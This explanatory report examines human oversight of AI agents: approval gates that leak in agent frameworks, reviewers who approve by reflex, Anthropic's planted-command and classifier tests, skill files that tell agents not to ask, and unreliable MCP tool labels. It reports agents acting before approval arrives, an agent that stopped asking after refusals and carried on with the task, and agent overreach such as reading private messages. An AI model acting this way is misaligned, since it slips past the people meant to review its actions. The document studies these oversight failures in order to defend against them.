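Hand-written tests might exaggerate a problem if their layouts happen to be unusually prone to it, so Khan generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight nodes and ran them on the Python version of LangGraph. Each workflow had one approval gate in a random place and one to three side effects. In each step, LangGraph runs every branch that is ready and waits for them all to finish before starting the next step.

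| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same step as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the gate | 0 of 363 |

So the gate blocks every action that comes after it, and the leak lasts for exactly one step. A simple precaution for LangGraph developers is to place every action that the approval should cover after the gate. This is harder when the model picks several tools in one turn, because its choice then determines which actions run together. The sweep covers only LangGraph, and the other frameworks have only the hand-written tests.

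Another possible remedy is a durable-execution engine, software that records each finished piece of work so that a process can survive a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known example. An action completed before the wait for approval ran only once, even after he forced Temporal to replay the whole history. But a parallel action still ran during the wait, and a later rejection could not undo it. A cancelled action went through unless its code regularly reported back to the engine. An action that overran its deadline also went through.

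Temporal's documentation describes cancellation and timeouts this way, and it does not imply that waiting in one branch pauses the others. Khan therefore does not count the results as violations of documented behavior. Moving the complaints agent to Temporal would prevent some duplicate refunds, but the agent would still send the e-mail too early.

### How often models trigger the leak

A parallel leak can happen only when a model plans the consequential call in the same turn as another call. Khan wrote ten tasks to measure how often models do this. Each task offered one consequential tool and two harmless read-only tools. Khan ran each task 100 times per model and stopped each run when the model called the consequential tool, before the tool executed.

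GPT-4o produced the triggering plan in 14% of the runs in which it called that tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o produced the plan in 75 of 100 runs on a clean-up task and never on a transfer task, where Claude produced it in 34 of 100.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 had rates at or near zero, but a control suggests these rates aren't evidence of how the models treat risky actions. Khan removed the consequential tool from one task, leaving only the two harmless ones. GPT-4o called both together in 12 of 15 trials, while the other three models never did so in 90. Khan had reached all five models through one shared service, and when he used other connections, Llama's rate rose to 8%. A newer Gemini model had a rate of about 2%, and a newer DeepSeek model stayed at zero.

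Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and gave each 300 runs across the three tasks most likely to trigger the leak. The consequential action ran during the approval pause in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek, for a total of 215 of 1,200 runs (about 18%). Every time a model produced the triggering plan, the action ran.

This last result is less striking than it sounds. Khan's test program put the approval question on one branch and the consequential action on the branch beside it, and the random workflows had already shown that LangGraph always runs an action in that position. The live runs show that real models produce such plans and that nothing later in the chain catches them, but not that LangGraph would let through a refund whose own code contains the pause. In that layout, which LangChain documents, the pause function halts the code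 before it reaches the payment.

### How far the results reach

The leak Khan had tested for did not appear on tasks he had not written himself. He ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. In 71 of these turns, the model called at least one tool that would need approval, but it never called a harmless reading tool in the same turn. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made their changes one at a time.

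Claude always made its changes one at a time, but GPT-4o combined two or more in nine of its 52 such turns. Combining changes is more serious because a decision about one does not hold back the others. Khan also wrote five tasks that each call for two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying people, and GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. The benchmark's reference solutions need at least two changes in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. Where the leak is rare, it is therefore because the models tend to make one change at a time. No framework in the study enforces this, and future models may not do the same.

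Public bug reports also provide little evidence of the main failure, in which an action runs while somebody is still deciding about it. Khan searched the frameworks' issue trackers and found 13 reports that directly matched his categories, but none of them describes this failure. Six concern repeated work after a resume, two concern runs that continued after cancellation, and five concern several approval requests open at once. Khan plausibly suggests that operators may not notice the failure when it happens, but the lack of reports could also mean that it rarely happens.

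Khan is the study's only author and also built the repair it recommends. Repeating the tests in several environments makes accidental results less likely, but it does not test his view of what an approval should cover, which is open to dispute. The framework results apply to particular releases, and Khan checked only LangGraph in more than one. The model rates may become outdated sooner, because GPT-4o came out in 2024 and newer models could combine calls more or less often. The tools in the authored tasks returned prepared answers, and Khan could not test hosted commercial platforms because they offer no local program to instrument. He does not claim to know how often any of these failures occurs in production.

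### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that a tool has to ask before it acts. A few lines of code around the tool send it three things: the run's identifier, a key that names the action (say, the refund for one particular order), and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then goes through its checks in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
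2. If it has already released this key in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this key, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. The framework can still start a branch too early, but the branch now receives a "held" reply and changes nothing outside the agent. When the 1,200 live runs were repeated with SoundGate, no consequential action took effect during the pause. The same was true in 300 runs on each of LlamaIndex Workflows and the JavaScript version of LangGraph, where GPT-4o had caused 121 and 143 leaks without SoundGate.

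SoundGate holds only what the operator has marked as needing approval. In the refund example, an unmarked e-mail would still go out. Each action also needs its own key, which must stay the same when the step is repeated. If the code makes a new key for every attempt, SoundGate cannot detect a duplicate refund, and if two genuine refunds share a key, it rejects the second.

Khan proved with formal methods that a mathematical model of these rules satisfies its safety properties. He then compared the model with the running program over 12 million random operations and found no mismatches. He also found two bugs in earlier versions of SoundGate, including one that could cause it to release the same action twice.

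SoundGate adds very little delay compared with the time a person needs to decide. In 20 simulated retail conversations with automatic approval, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change and released all 20 changes. If it also writes every decision to disk before replying, so that a crash cannot erase the record, the delay is typically 7 to 11 milliseconds. Reduced availability is a bigger drawback, because the tools will not act while SoundGate is down. SoundGate also cannot recall a payment that it has already released.

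All of this depends on complete mediation, because a tool that the developer forgets to connect can act without approval. Khan addresses this with operating-system rules that block a tool's network connections to anything except SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of making an unapproved payment. These rules work on Linux, and actions that go through shared files or memory need further rules. The connecting code is only 22 lines of Python, but Khan considers the real work of integration to be finding every tool with side effects in a real codebase.

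### Changes since July

LangGraph's developers have since improved how it matches approvals to requests. Version 1.2.20, released on 5 November, gives each request within a task its own identifier and adds a strict mode that rejects outdated answers, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Khan had pointed to a maintainer's open issue about the missing identifiers, in which a step with two pending requests restarted after an answer to only one. None of the changes listed for versions 1.2.20 to 1.2.24 makes parallel branches wait during a pause. LangChain has also added an option to raise a separate approval request for each tool call and plans to make it the default in the next major release.

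Khan's August follow-up, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), qualifies two entries in the results table. CrewAI, which he had not tested for repeats earlier, repeated completed actions when restored from a checkpoint, contrary to the feature's description. LlamaIndex Workflows repeated work from unfinished steps, as its manual warns, so its "no" in the table applies only to finished steps.

Zhan and colleagues' findings on newer releases agree with Khan's cancellation results, though they did not rerun his tests. They report that version 0.24.0 of OpenAI's framework cancels asynchronous tools at their next opportunity but does not stop synchronous ones. In LangGraph 1.2.16, a tool call may already have started when the operator stops the run. None of the seven products they compared has a check at the point where an action takes effect.

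An operator can test the stop button directly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, recommends pressing Stop at every phase of a run: before a request goes out, in the middle of an answer, while an approval request is open, during a tool call and during a wait before a retry. Each time, the tester checks that no new tool call or model request starts. The guide advises 30 repetitions with an approval request open, because failures to stop depend on timing. In one fault it describes, the approval request stays on the screen after Stop, and clicking "Allow" still runs the action. One stop test on the authors' own software failed once in ten grouped runs, so an operator who tried the button once would probably have missed the fault. The authors never found its cause.

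## Is an agent supervised if people approve almost everything?

Suppose the gate on the complaints agent works as designed, and every refund above $50 waits for an employee's decision. The employee answers about 200 requests a day between phone calls, and nearly all are fine. After a few weeks, she clicks "approve" as soon as each one appears. When the agent misreads an order and proposes a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, she approves it.

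The log now shows who approved each large refund and when, so the records match the deployment's declared level, "a person approves every material action". But nobody decided that the customer should get $400. The developers had let the agent propose any amount because an employee would check it, and the employee assumed that the software had already checked it.

### The approval log sets the tier

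*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases. It is a working draft from a group around MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The draft sorts deployments into autonomy tiers from T0 to T4, where a higher number means less human involvement. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees which resource it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

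Under the rule, a setting that requires approval is only initial evidence for T2. The deployment reaches T2 when its approval log shows that reviewers take time over proposals, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If the log shows that reviewers consistently accept proposals by reflex, the deployment is at T3, "notwithstanding the software's configuration". This reverses SAE International's rule for cars, under which a driver's behaviour doesn't change the level. Hsu and colleagues consider the log indispensable even when an independent assessor tests everything else.

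T3 may still be too generous a rating for the complaints agent. A T3 agent has to recognise a hazard and hand the case to a person, but developers who expected an employee to check every refund may never have built that handoff. If they didn't, there is no safeguard once the employee stops checking. The draft's U status ("unprofiled") covers deployments with an unspecified fallback, and it seems a better fit until the operator has built and tested a handoff.

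### What each indicator can miss

Hsu and colleagues name four signs of real review that an operator can look for. They set no thresholds and say that assigning a tier from indicator values still needs field validation. Each sign also has an innocent or misleading explanation.

| Indicator | Pattern that suggests real review | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | Reviewers take longer over large or unusual actions | A request can sit open while the reviewer is at lunch; an expert can judge a simple refund in two seconds |
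| Edit rate | Reviewers sometimes correct a proposal | Some gates offer only "approve" and "reject"; an edit may fix the wording and leave a wrong amount |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers sometimes refuse | A reliable agent gives them little to refuse; a careless reviewer may refuse the wrong proposals |
| Display of the affected resource | The request names the order, account or file | The reviewer may not read it |

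They therefore add two checks on the quality of the decisions. In the first, someone re-examines a sample of past reviews. In the second, which they call habituation testing, the operator occasionally inserts a harmless but materially wrong proposal, records whether the reviewer rejects it, and intercepts the proposal before it takes effect.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

A hypothetical example shows why planting errors to test reviewers is useful. Two employees each review 1,000 refund proposals and approve 950. The operator has planted 20 errors in each batch, and the agent has made another 30. Suppose that each reviewer catches the agent's errors at the same rate as the planted ones.

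| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Planted errors rejected | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| The agent's own errors rejected | 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 5 of 950 | 45 of 950 |

A and B both approve 95% of the agent's refunds, but A lets three wrong refunds through, while B lets through 27 and turns down 45 customers who should have been paid.

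If *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of correct ones she rejects, the approval rate is

a = 1 − ec − (1 − e)f

Here e is 5% for both reviewers. For A, c is 90% and f is about 0.5%; for B, c is 10% and f is about 4.7%. Both combinations give an approval rate of 95%, so the operator can't work out e, c and f from that rate alone. A perfect reviewer, who rejects every error and nothing else, has an approval rate of 1 − e, which is 99% if the agent is wrong once in 100 proposals. A very high approval rate can therefore come from a good agent, a bad reviewer or both.

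Planting errors avoids this problem because the operator knows in advance which proposals are wrong and can measure the catch rate, c, directly. Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish these two reviewers. The 95% confidence interval for c is about 68% to 99% for A and about 1% to 32% for B. Twenty would not reliably distinguish a reviewer who catches 18 from one who catches 15.

The result also depends on which errors the operator plants. A $40,000 refund for a kettle is easier to spot than the errors the agent actually makes, so testing with it would overstate how well the reviewer catches real ones. Reviewers who know about the tests may look harder, which is useful but may not last if the tests stop. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. They also want safeguards against employers using the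 results to punish staff.

### How people answer permission prompts

The most detailed usage figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of prompt, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful. By the arithmetic above, neither figure shows that users are careless, because most commands are probably routine and safe.

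The August post reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for their approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the 39% isn't a rate of caught errors. It does show that users of the same product make real decisions when the request concerns something they care about.

In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model classified the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average. Users who must approve every command are therefore reviewing the part of the work they have mostly delegated.

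Many users have turned off some permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. The 97% excludes actions that these users were never asked to approve.

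Users also seem to approve more as they gain experience. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users gave the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. That could reflect earned trust, fatigue, or simply that people had found the setting for automatic approval, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

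For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring".

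Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. An operator should therefore look at approvals of large refunds separately from those of small ones. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits and may well overstate their care.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that past approvals are poor evidence for software to learn from. A user who has clicked "allow" 50 times may have been tired or in a hurry, and may not want the software to allow the action from now on. Rejections can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on with the task, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. In a log, those refusals would look like active review, whatever the agent did next.

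### What happened when testers saw a dangerous command

Anthropic ran a planted test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

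The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They rejected it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. If the employee on the complaints agent behaved similarly, her rejection rate would fall to about 5% after the first 50 of her 200 daily requests.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a mistake, which probably lowered the catch rate. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have raised it. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between people with long sessions and people with short ones, unless Anthropic chose the timing at random. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far too low for an operator to assume that an approval gate provides review just because someone answers it.

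### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Tiredness during a session may pass after a break, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that there is a more lasting problem, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument starts with the user's workload. She has her own job to do and must also supervise an agent that produces reasoning, tool calls and results faster than she can read them. Because most requests are routine, she settles into quick, automatic judgements, and people do not easily switch from those to deliberate analysis in the middle of a task. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep her skills fresh. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to step in as the system does more. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible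 feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that a careful reviewer would have rejected.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older automation or from general use of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Anthropic's planted test supports its claim about attention within a session. A lasting loss of skill is harder to establish, because researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months.

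The premise that skill matters has better support. In Anthropic's study of expertise, among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with apparently expert users still ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with apparent novices. If years of approving refunds leave an employee unable to work out a refund herself, she will presumably be less help when the agent gets one wrong. But the study compares different people, so it doesn't show whether experts lose their skill by supervising agents.

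Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at important moments and help users regain an overview of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills in the underlying work. Hsu and colleagues similarly suggest that a deployment may need forced engagement at specific hazards to stay at T2. With the complaints agent, for example, the employee could have to enter the correct amount herself for any refund above $300 before seeing the agent's proposal. Doing this 200 times a day would be intolerable, so the operator would have to choose the cases carefully.

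### Requests that never reach the reviewer

An approval log also includes only the requests that reached a person. If an agent asks for approval only because its instructions tell it to, new instructions can change how often it asks.

A common source of instructions is the agent skill, a reusable file that an agent loads when a task matches the file's description. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million English-language skills from public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They searched for loosening directives, which are lines that reduce a person's control over what the agent does. About one skill in 17, or some 88,000, contained at least one. Of these directives, 70.1% applied unconditionally rather than only in, say, a test environment.

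Directives that tighten oversight are more common than those that loosen it. Sanko and Tian picked out lines whose wording suggested they might concern oversight and labelled a sample by hand, finding that 36.4% tightened oversight and 13.3% loosened it. The one-in-17 figure is less certain because it comes from an automatic detector. On 400 hand-labelled lines, the detector found 61% of the loosening directives, and about 70% of the lines it flagged as loosening did loosen oversight.

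Most of these directives aren't malicious; their writers wanted a task to run without interruptions. The study counts published files, so it does not measure how often agents load or follow them. A loosening directive could make an operator's approval log look better, because with fewer requests the employee might spend longer on each one and reject more of them, while other refunds went out without any request.

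### Would fewer prompts protect better?

A critic of approval gates could cite these findings to argue for removing most of the prompts. If people catch about one dangerous command in seven, and fewer as the day goes on, an operator might do better to let software screen the actions and ask people only about the few that need judgement. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 deployment, where nobody approves actions at the time, may be safer than a T3 deployment with an unreliable human fallback, provided that the T4 deployment's designers have built and tested a safe way for it to fail.

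In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code uses a second model, called a classifier, to check actions that simpler rules have not already allowed. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in the planted test. Testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped only six of the commands the classifier allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have blocked 943 commands, barely more than the classifier blocked alone.

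Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because percentages of flagged sessions do not give the rate of harm across all sessions.

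The classifier does worse on subtler cases. In its earlier post, Anthropic reports testing the classifier on 52 real actions where the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so attentive people had caught at least some of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, which the user is much better placed to judge. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but in both posts the company still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure. This advice is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's interest in selling the product.

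The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives little support to another hope the critic might have, that people will look harder at the prompts that remain. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, meaning that the agent went beyond its assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and left the other ten for people to decide, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

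| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model screens, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The second group is the fairest test of the critic's hope, because the model had removed only harmless prompts. People in this group still blocked no more overreach than people who answered all 18 prompts. They spent about 12 seconds per prompt instead of eight, which would have made them look more careful in an approval log, but the difference may be only because the model had removed the easy prompts.

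Standing rules did worse still, about 20 percentage points behind deciding every action, after statistical adjustment. Participants who set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

Yan's task took about 11 minutes, which is probably too short to cause the fatigue that Anthropic measured, so fewer prompts might help more over a full working day. Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach. For example, most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have wanted the call. Approval of a planted refund for the wrong amount would be harder to explain that way.

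The two experiments support automatic screening for clear dangers, but the benefit comes from what the software blocks, not from closer attention to the remaining prompts. An operator who adopts it should keep a person reviewing actions where consent or context matters, run planted tests on both that person and the classifier, and update the declared level. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, except where a user or administrator had chosen another setting. If a company relied on the old default and still declares that a developer approves every command, its declaration is now wrong, even though it may be better protected than before.

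## How often do agent tools behave as their labels say?

An operator who wants fewer approval requests has to decide which tool calls can go ahead without one. Calls that only read data are the obvious candidates. But the operator of the complaints agent did not write most of its tools, and cannot tell from a name such as "check refund" whether a call changes anything. Some oversight tools decide this from the tool annotations that publishers attach.

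### The four labels

MCP has had four such labels since March 2025. Each is a true-or-false field with a default for publishers who leave it out.

| Label | Meaning when true | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not just add things | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
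| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended outside world, such as the web | True |

By default, the agent's program should treat an unlabelled tool as one that could destroy data and reach outside systems. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, read-only tools do not create, update or delete data "in any system", and the labels destructiveHint and idempotentHint matter mostly for tools that are not read-only.

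A tool's publisher fills in its labels, and nothing in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) checks them. The MCP specification requires the agent's program to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March 2026 post, the MCP project explained that each program sets how much weight it gives the labels. Most programs treat a server as trusted once someone has installed it. Installing a server therefore makes these programs trust its labels, even though the person installing it probably hasn't looked at them.

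When the project first discussed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a program could use a flag known to be untrustworthy. As a compromise, the project called every label a hint. The March post says that annotations "aren't enforcement" and recommends network controls or sandboxing to anyone who needs a guarantee.

### A gate that relies on the publisher

ChatGPT's mode for testing MCP tools asks the user to confirm write actions by default, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. It treats tools labeled readOnlyHint as read-only and all others as write actions. OpenAI's programming agent Codex gained a similar option in July. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that tools declared read-only run without interruption, while all others trigger an approval request.

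The complaints agent could have a gate of this kind. Its payment company publishes a "check refund" tool that reports whether an order qualifies for a refund, and labels it read-only. Later, a developer there makes the tool open a claim whenever an order qualifies, but nobody updates the label. The company pays open claims overnight. When the agent checks a $400 order that qualifies, the gate reads the label and lets the call through, and the customer gets the money.

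Every part of the operator's own system worked as configured, and the gate's log accurately records a call to a tool labelled read-only. But the operator cannot claim that a person approves every large refund, only that a person approves calls to tools that their publishers have not labelled read-only.

Some products rely on the label less. OpenAI's Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. This rule catches contradictory labels, but it would miss "check refund", whose labels agree with each other. *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, a guide for Microsoft's VS Code editor, tells tool publishers not to assume that readOnlyHint bypasses approval. In the older version of that system, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, the label does affect whether the user sees an approval request. The same label can therefore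 switch off an approval request in one product but not in another.

A tool's label can be missing, uninformative or false. If it is missing, a cautious gate requests approval too often. An uninformative label may be accurate, but it gives the gate no basis for requesting or skipping approval. If a tool that writes data is labeled read-only, the gate does not request approval when it should.

### Missing labels

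*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) gives the best figure for locally installed tools. The official MCP registry, where publishers list their servers, held 24,135 servers on 22 August. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active ones that run on the user's machine and come from npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 started, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and two were unavailable.

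The 195 servers listed 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. An earlier, unreleased run found four servers that annotated only some of their tools, so partial annotation does occur, but it is rare.

Publishers label either all of a server's tools or none, so the sample's 2,766 tools reflect only 194 labeling decisions, one per server. One server has 300 tools, so its publisher's choice moves the share of tools without labels by almost 11 percentage points. The share of servers without labels is steadier, at 63% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 69%).

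Afsar had earlier used the same instrument on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, 16 of which started. Only 41.5% of the tools on those 16 lacked annotations. He attributes this to hand-picked samples containing many reference servers, which carry labels. Product directories probably add to the effect. OpenAI lists incorrect or missing labels as a common reason for rejecting a submission to its directory, and Anthropic also checks how a publisher has annotated each tool. A researcher who starts from well-known servers is therefore likely to find ones that someone has already checked for labels. With only 16 servers in the hand-picked group, though, some of the gap could be due to chance.

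The random sample is also incomplete, because Afsar could not count the labels on servers that need credentials. These servers are often the ones that act on somebody's account, so a payment tool like the one behind the complaints agent would probably have been among the 53.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) report figures for hosted servers, which run on the publisher's machines. They copied the full registry on 27 July and requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers with a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Of those tools, 26.0% had no annotations. But one publisher, Pipeworx, accounts for 45.0% of the tools and labels all of its own. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no annotations, much closer to Afsar's figure.

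Missing labels mostly waste people's time. In *Quick Fix*, Taylor found that ChatGPT showed all his tools as write tools, although they only fetched articles from a website. He added the labels and the problem went away. Labelling does not always help, though. In the forum thread *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, users complain that ChatGPT asks for confirmation even with readOnlyHint set to true. Needless requests also weaken protection. Anthropic's planted test suggests that an employee who has to approve every harmless order lookup will probably be less alert when a wrong refund appears.

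### Labels that carry no information

In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, publishers had set destructiveHint on 65.8% of all tools, but the label was informative for a gate on only 12.9%. The label distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, so it is meaningful only for tools that make changes. On 52.8% of all tools, publishers had set destructiveHint but also declared the tool read-only. They declared only 3.1% of all tools capable of destructive changes. Excluding Pipeworx, the 12.9% and 3.1% figures become 11.7% and 3.2%.

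A publisher can also fill in a field without thinking about the particular tool. The most common combination in the census is read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, which appears on 39.9% of tools. Without Pipeworx, the figure falls to 7.3%, so the combination is largely one company's template. Submission forms can also make publishers enter values they haven't considered. In *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), a developer quotes an error message from OpenAI's form, which rejects a submission unless every tool has a true or false value for three of the four labels.

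Pipeworx's labels may all be accurate, but Trofimov and Novikov could not tell because they called no tools. A gate that skips approval for tools labeled read-only would exempt at least 52.8% of the tools in the census, or at least 26.0% with Pipeworx excluded.

Even an accurate label leaves out a lot. A web search tool can be read-only and still send a customer's name and order history to an outside company in its query. The Model Context Protocol project notes that the risk of a tool that searches e-mails depends on the other tools in the session. The idempotentHint label can mark a refund call as harmless to repeat, but it does not supply the key that a payment system needs to recognise a duplicate. No label covers how to check after a timeout whether a payment went through, or how to reverse it.

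### False descriptions

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether publishers' statements about their tools are true. They compared each tool's description (its name, inputs and explanatory text) with the code that runs when an agent calls it, but did not examine the four labels. The model reads the description when choosing a tool, so a false description can mislead the agent as well as its overseer.

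They call a tool inconsistent if

F_claimed ≠ F_actual or E_actual ⊄ E_claimed

where F is what the tool does for the user and E is the set of its effects on the surroundings. The second condition runs in one direction only. A tool that has an undisclosed effect is inconsistent, but a tool that discloses an effect it never has is not, at least on that condition. The definition covers seven categories, which the paper illustrates with a tool for searching local files by name.

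| Category | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Promises to search local and cloud files, but searches only local ones |
| Misclaimed function | Deletes the file instead |
| Ambiguous function | The description reads only "Process local files" |
| Undeclared resource use | Builds an index of the whole disk first |
| Undeclared change of state | Changes the folder's access permissions |
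| Undeclared data leak | Uploads the search query to an outside server |

Shi and colleagues started with an earlier collection of servers listed on several MCP marketplaces and kept the 2,214 written in Python, which had 19,200 tools. About 11% of the tools had no description, and 17,030 had a description and code that could be compared. Of those, 1,907 were inconsistent, which is 11.20% of the comparable tools and 9.93% of all tools. Inconsistent tools appeared on 35% of servers, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

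For an approval gate, these rates overstate the problem. Three quarters of the cases are mismatches of function, and the largest category, at 35.4%, is overclaiming. A tool that is labeled as searching cloud storage but doesn't is a nuisance, but usually not dangerous. Undeclared effects make up 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools (2.8% of those compared), and some of these tools only use too much disk space or computing power. However, the researchers counted each tool only under its main category, so some tools counted as functional mismatches also have undeclared effects.

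The real examples are more informative than the rates. One tool is described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. Another is supposed only to save generated code to a file, but it also changes the file's permissions so the computer can run it. A third is meant to repeat a message, but it adds a secret key from the server's settings to the reply.

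The most troubling case for an operator is a tool that submits orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, the tool requires "explicit user approval before execution", but its code submits orders without asking for approval. An operator who read the description could reasonably list a nonexistent approval gate and base the declared safety level on it.

### How far to trust the detector

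Shi and colleagues built a detector called DCIChecker because 17,030 tools were too many to read by hand. It collects each tool's main function, the helper functions it calls (up to three calls deep) and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to weigh the reasons for each and decide.

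The wording of the prompt strongly affects which inconsistencies are found. On real tools, the first prompt alone found only 47% of them. The second alone found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had none. Because the two answers often differed, 38% of the tools needed the third prompt.

The researchers tested the accuracy of the whole procedure on 200 tools it had flagged as inconsistent and 200 it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the passed tools were inconsistent. Precision (the share of flagged tools that were truly inconsistent) was 96%, and recall (the share of inconsistent tools that were flagged) was 97%.

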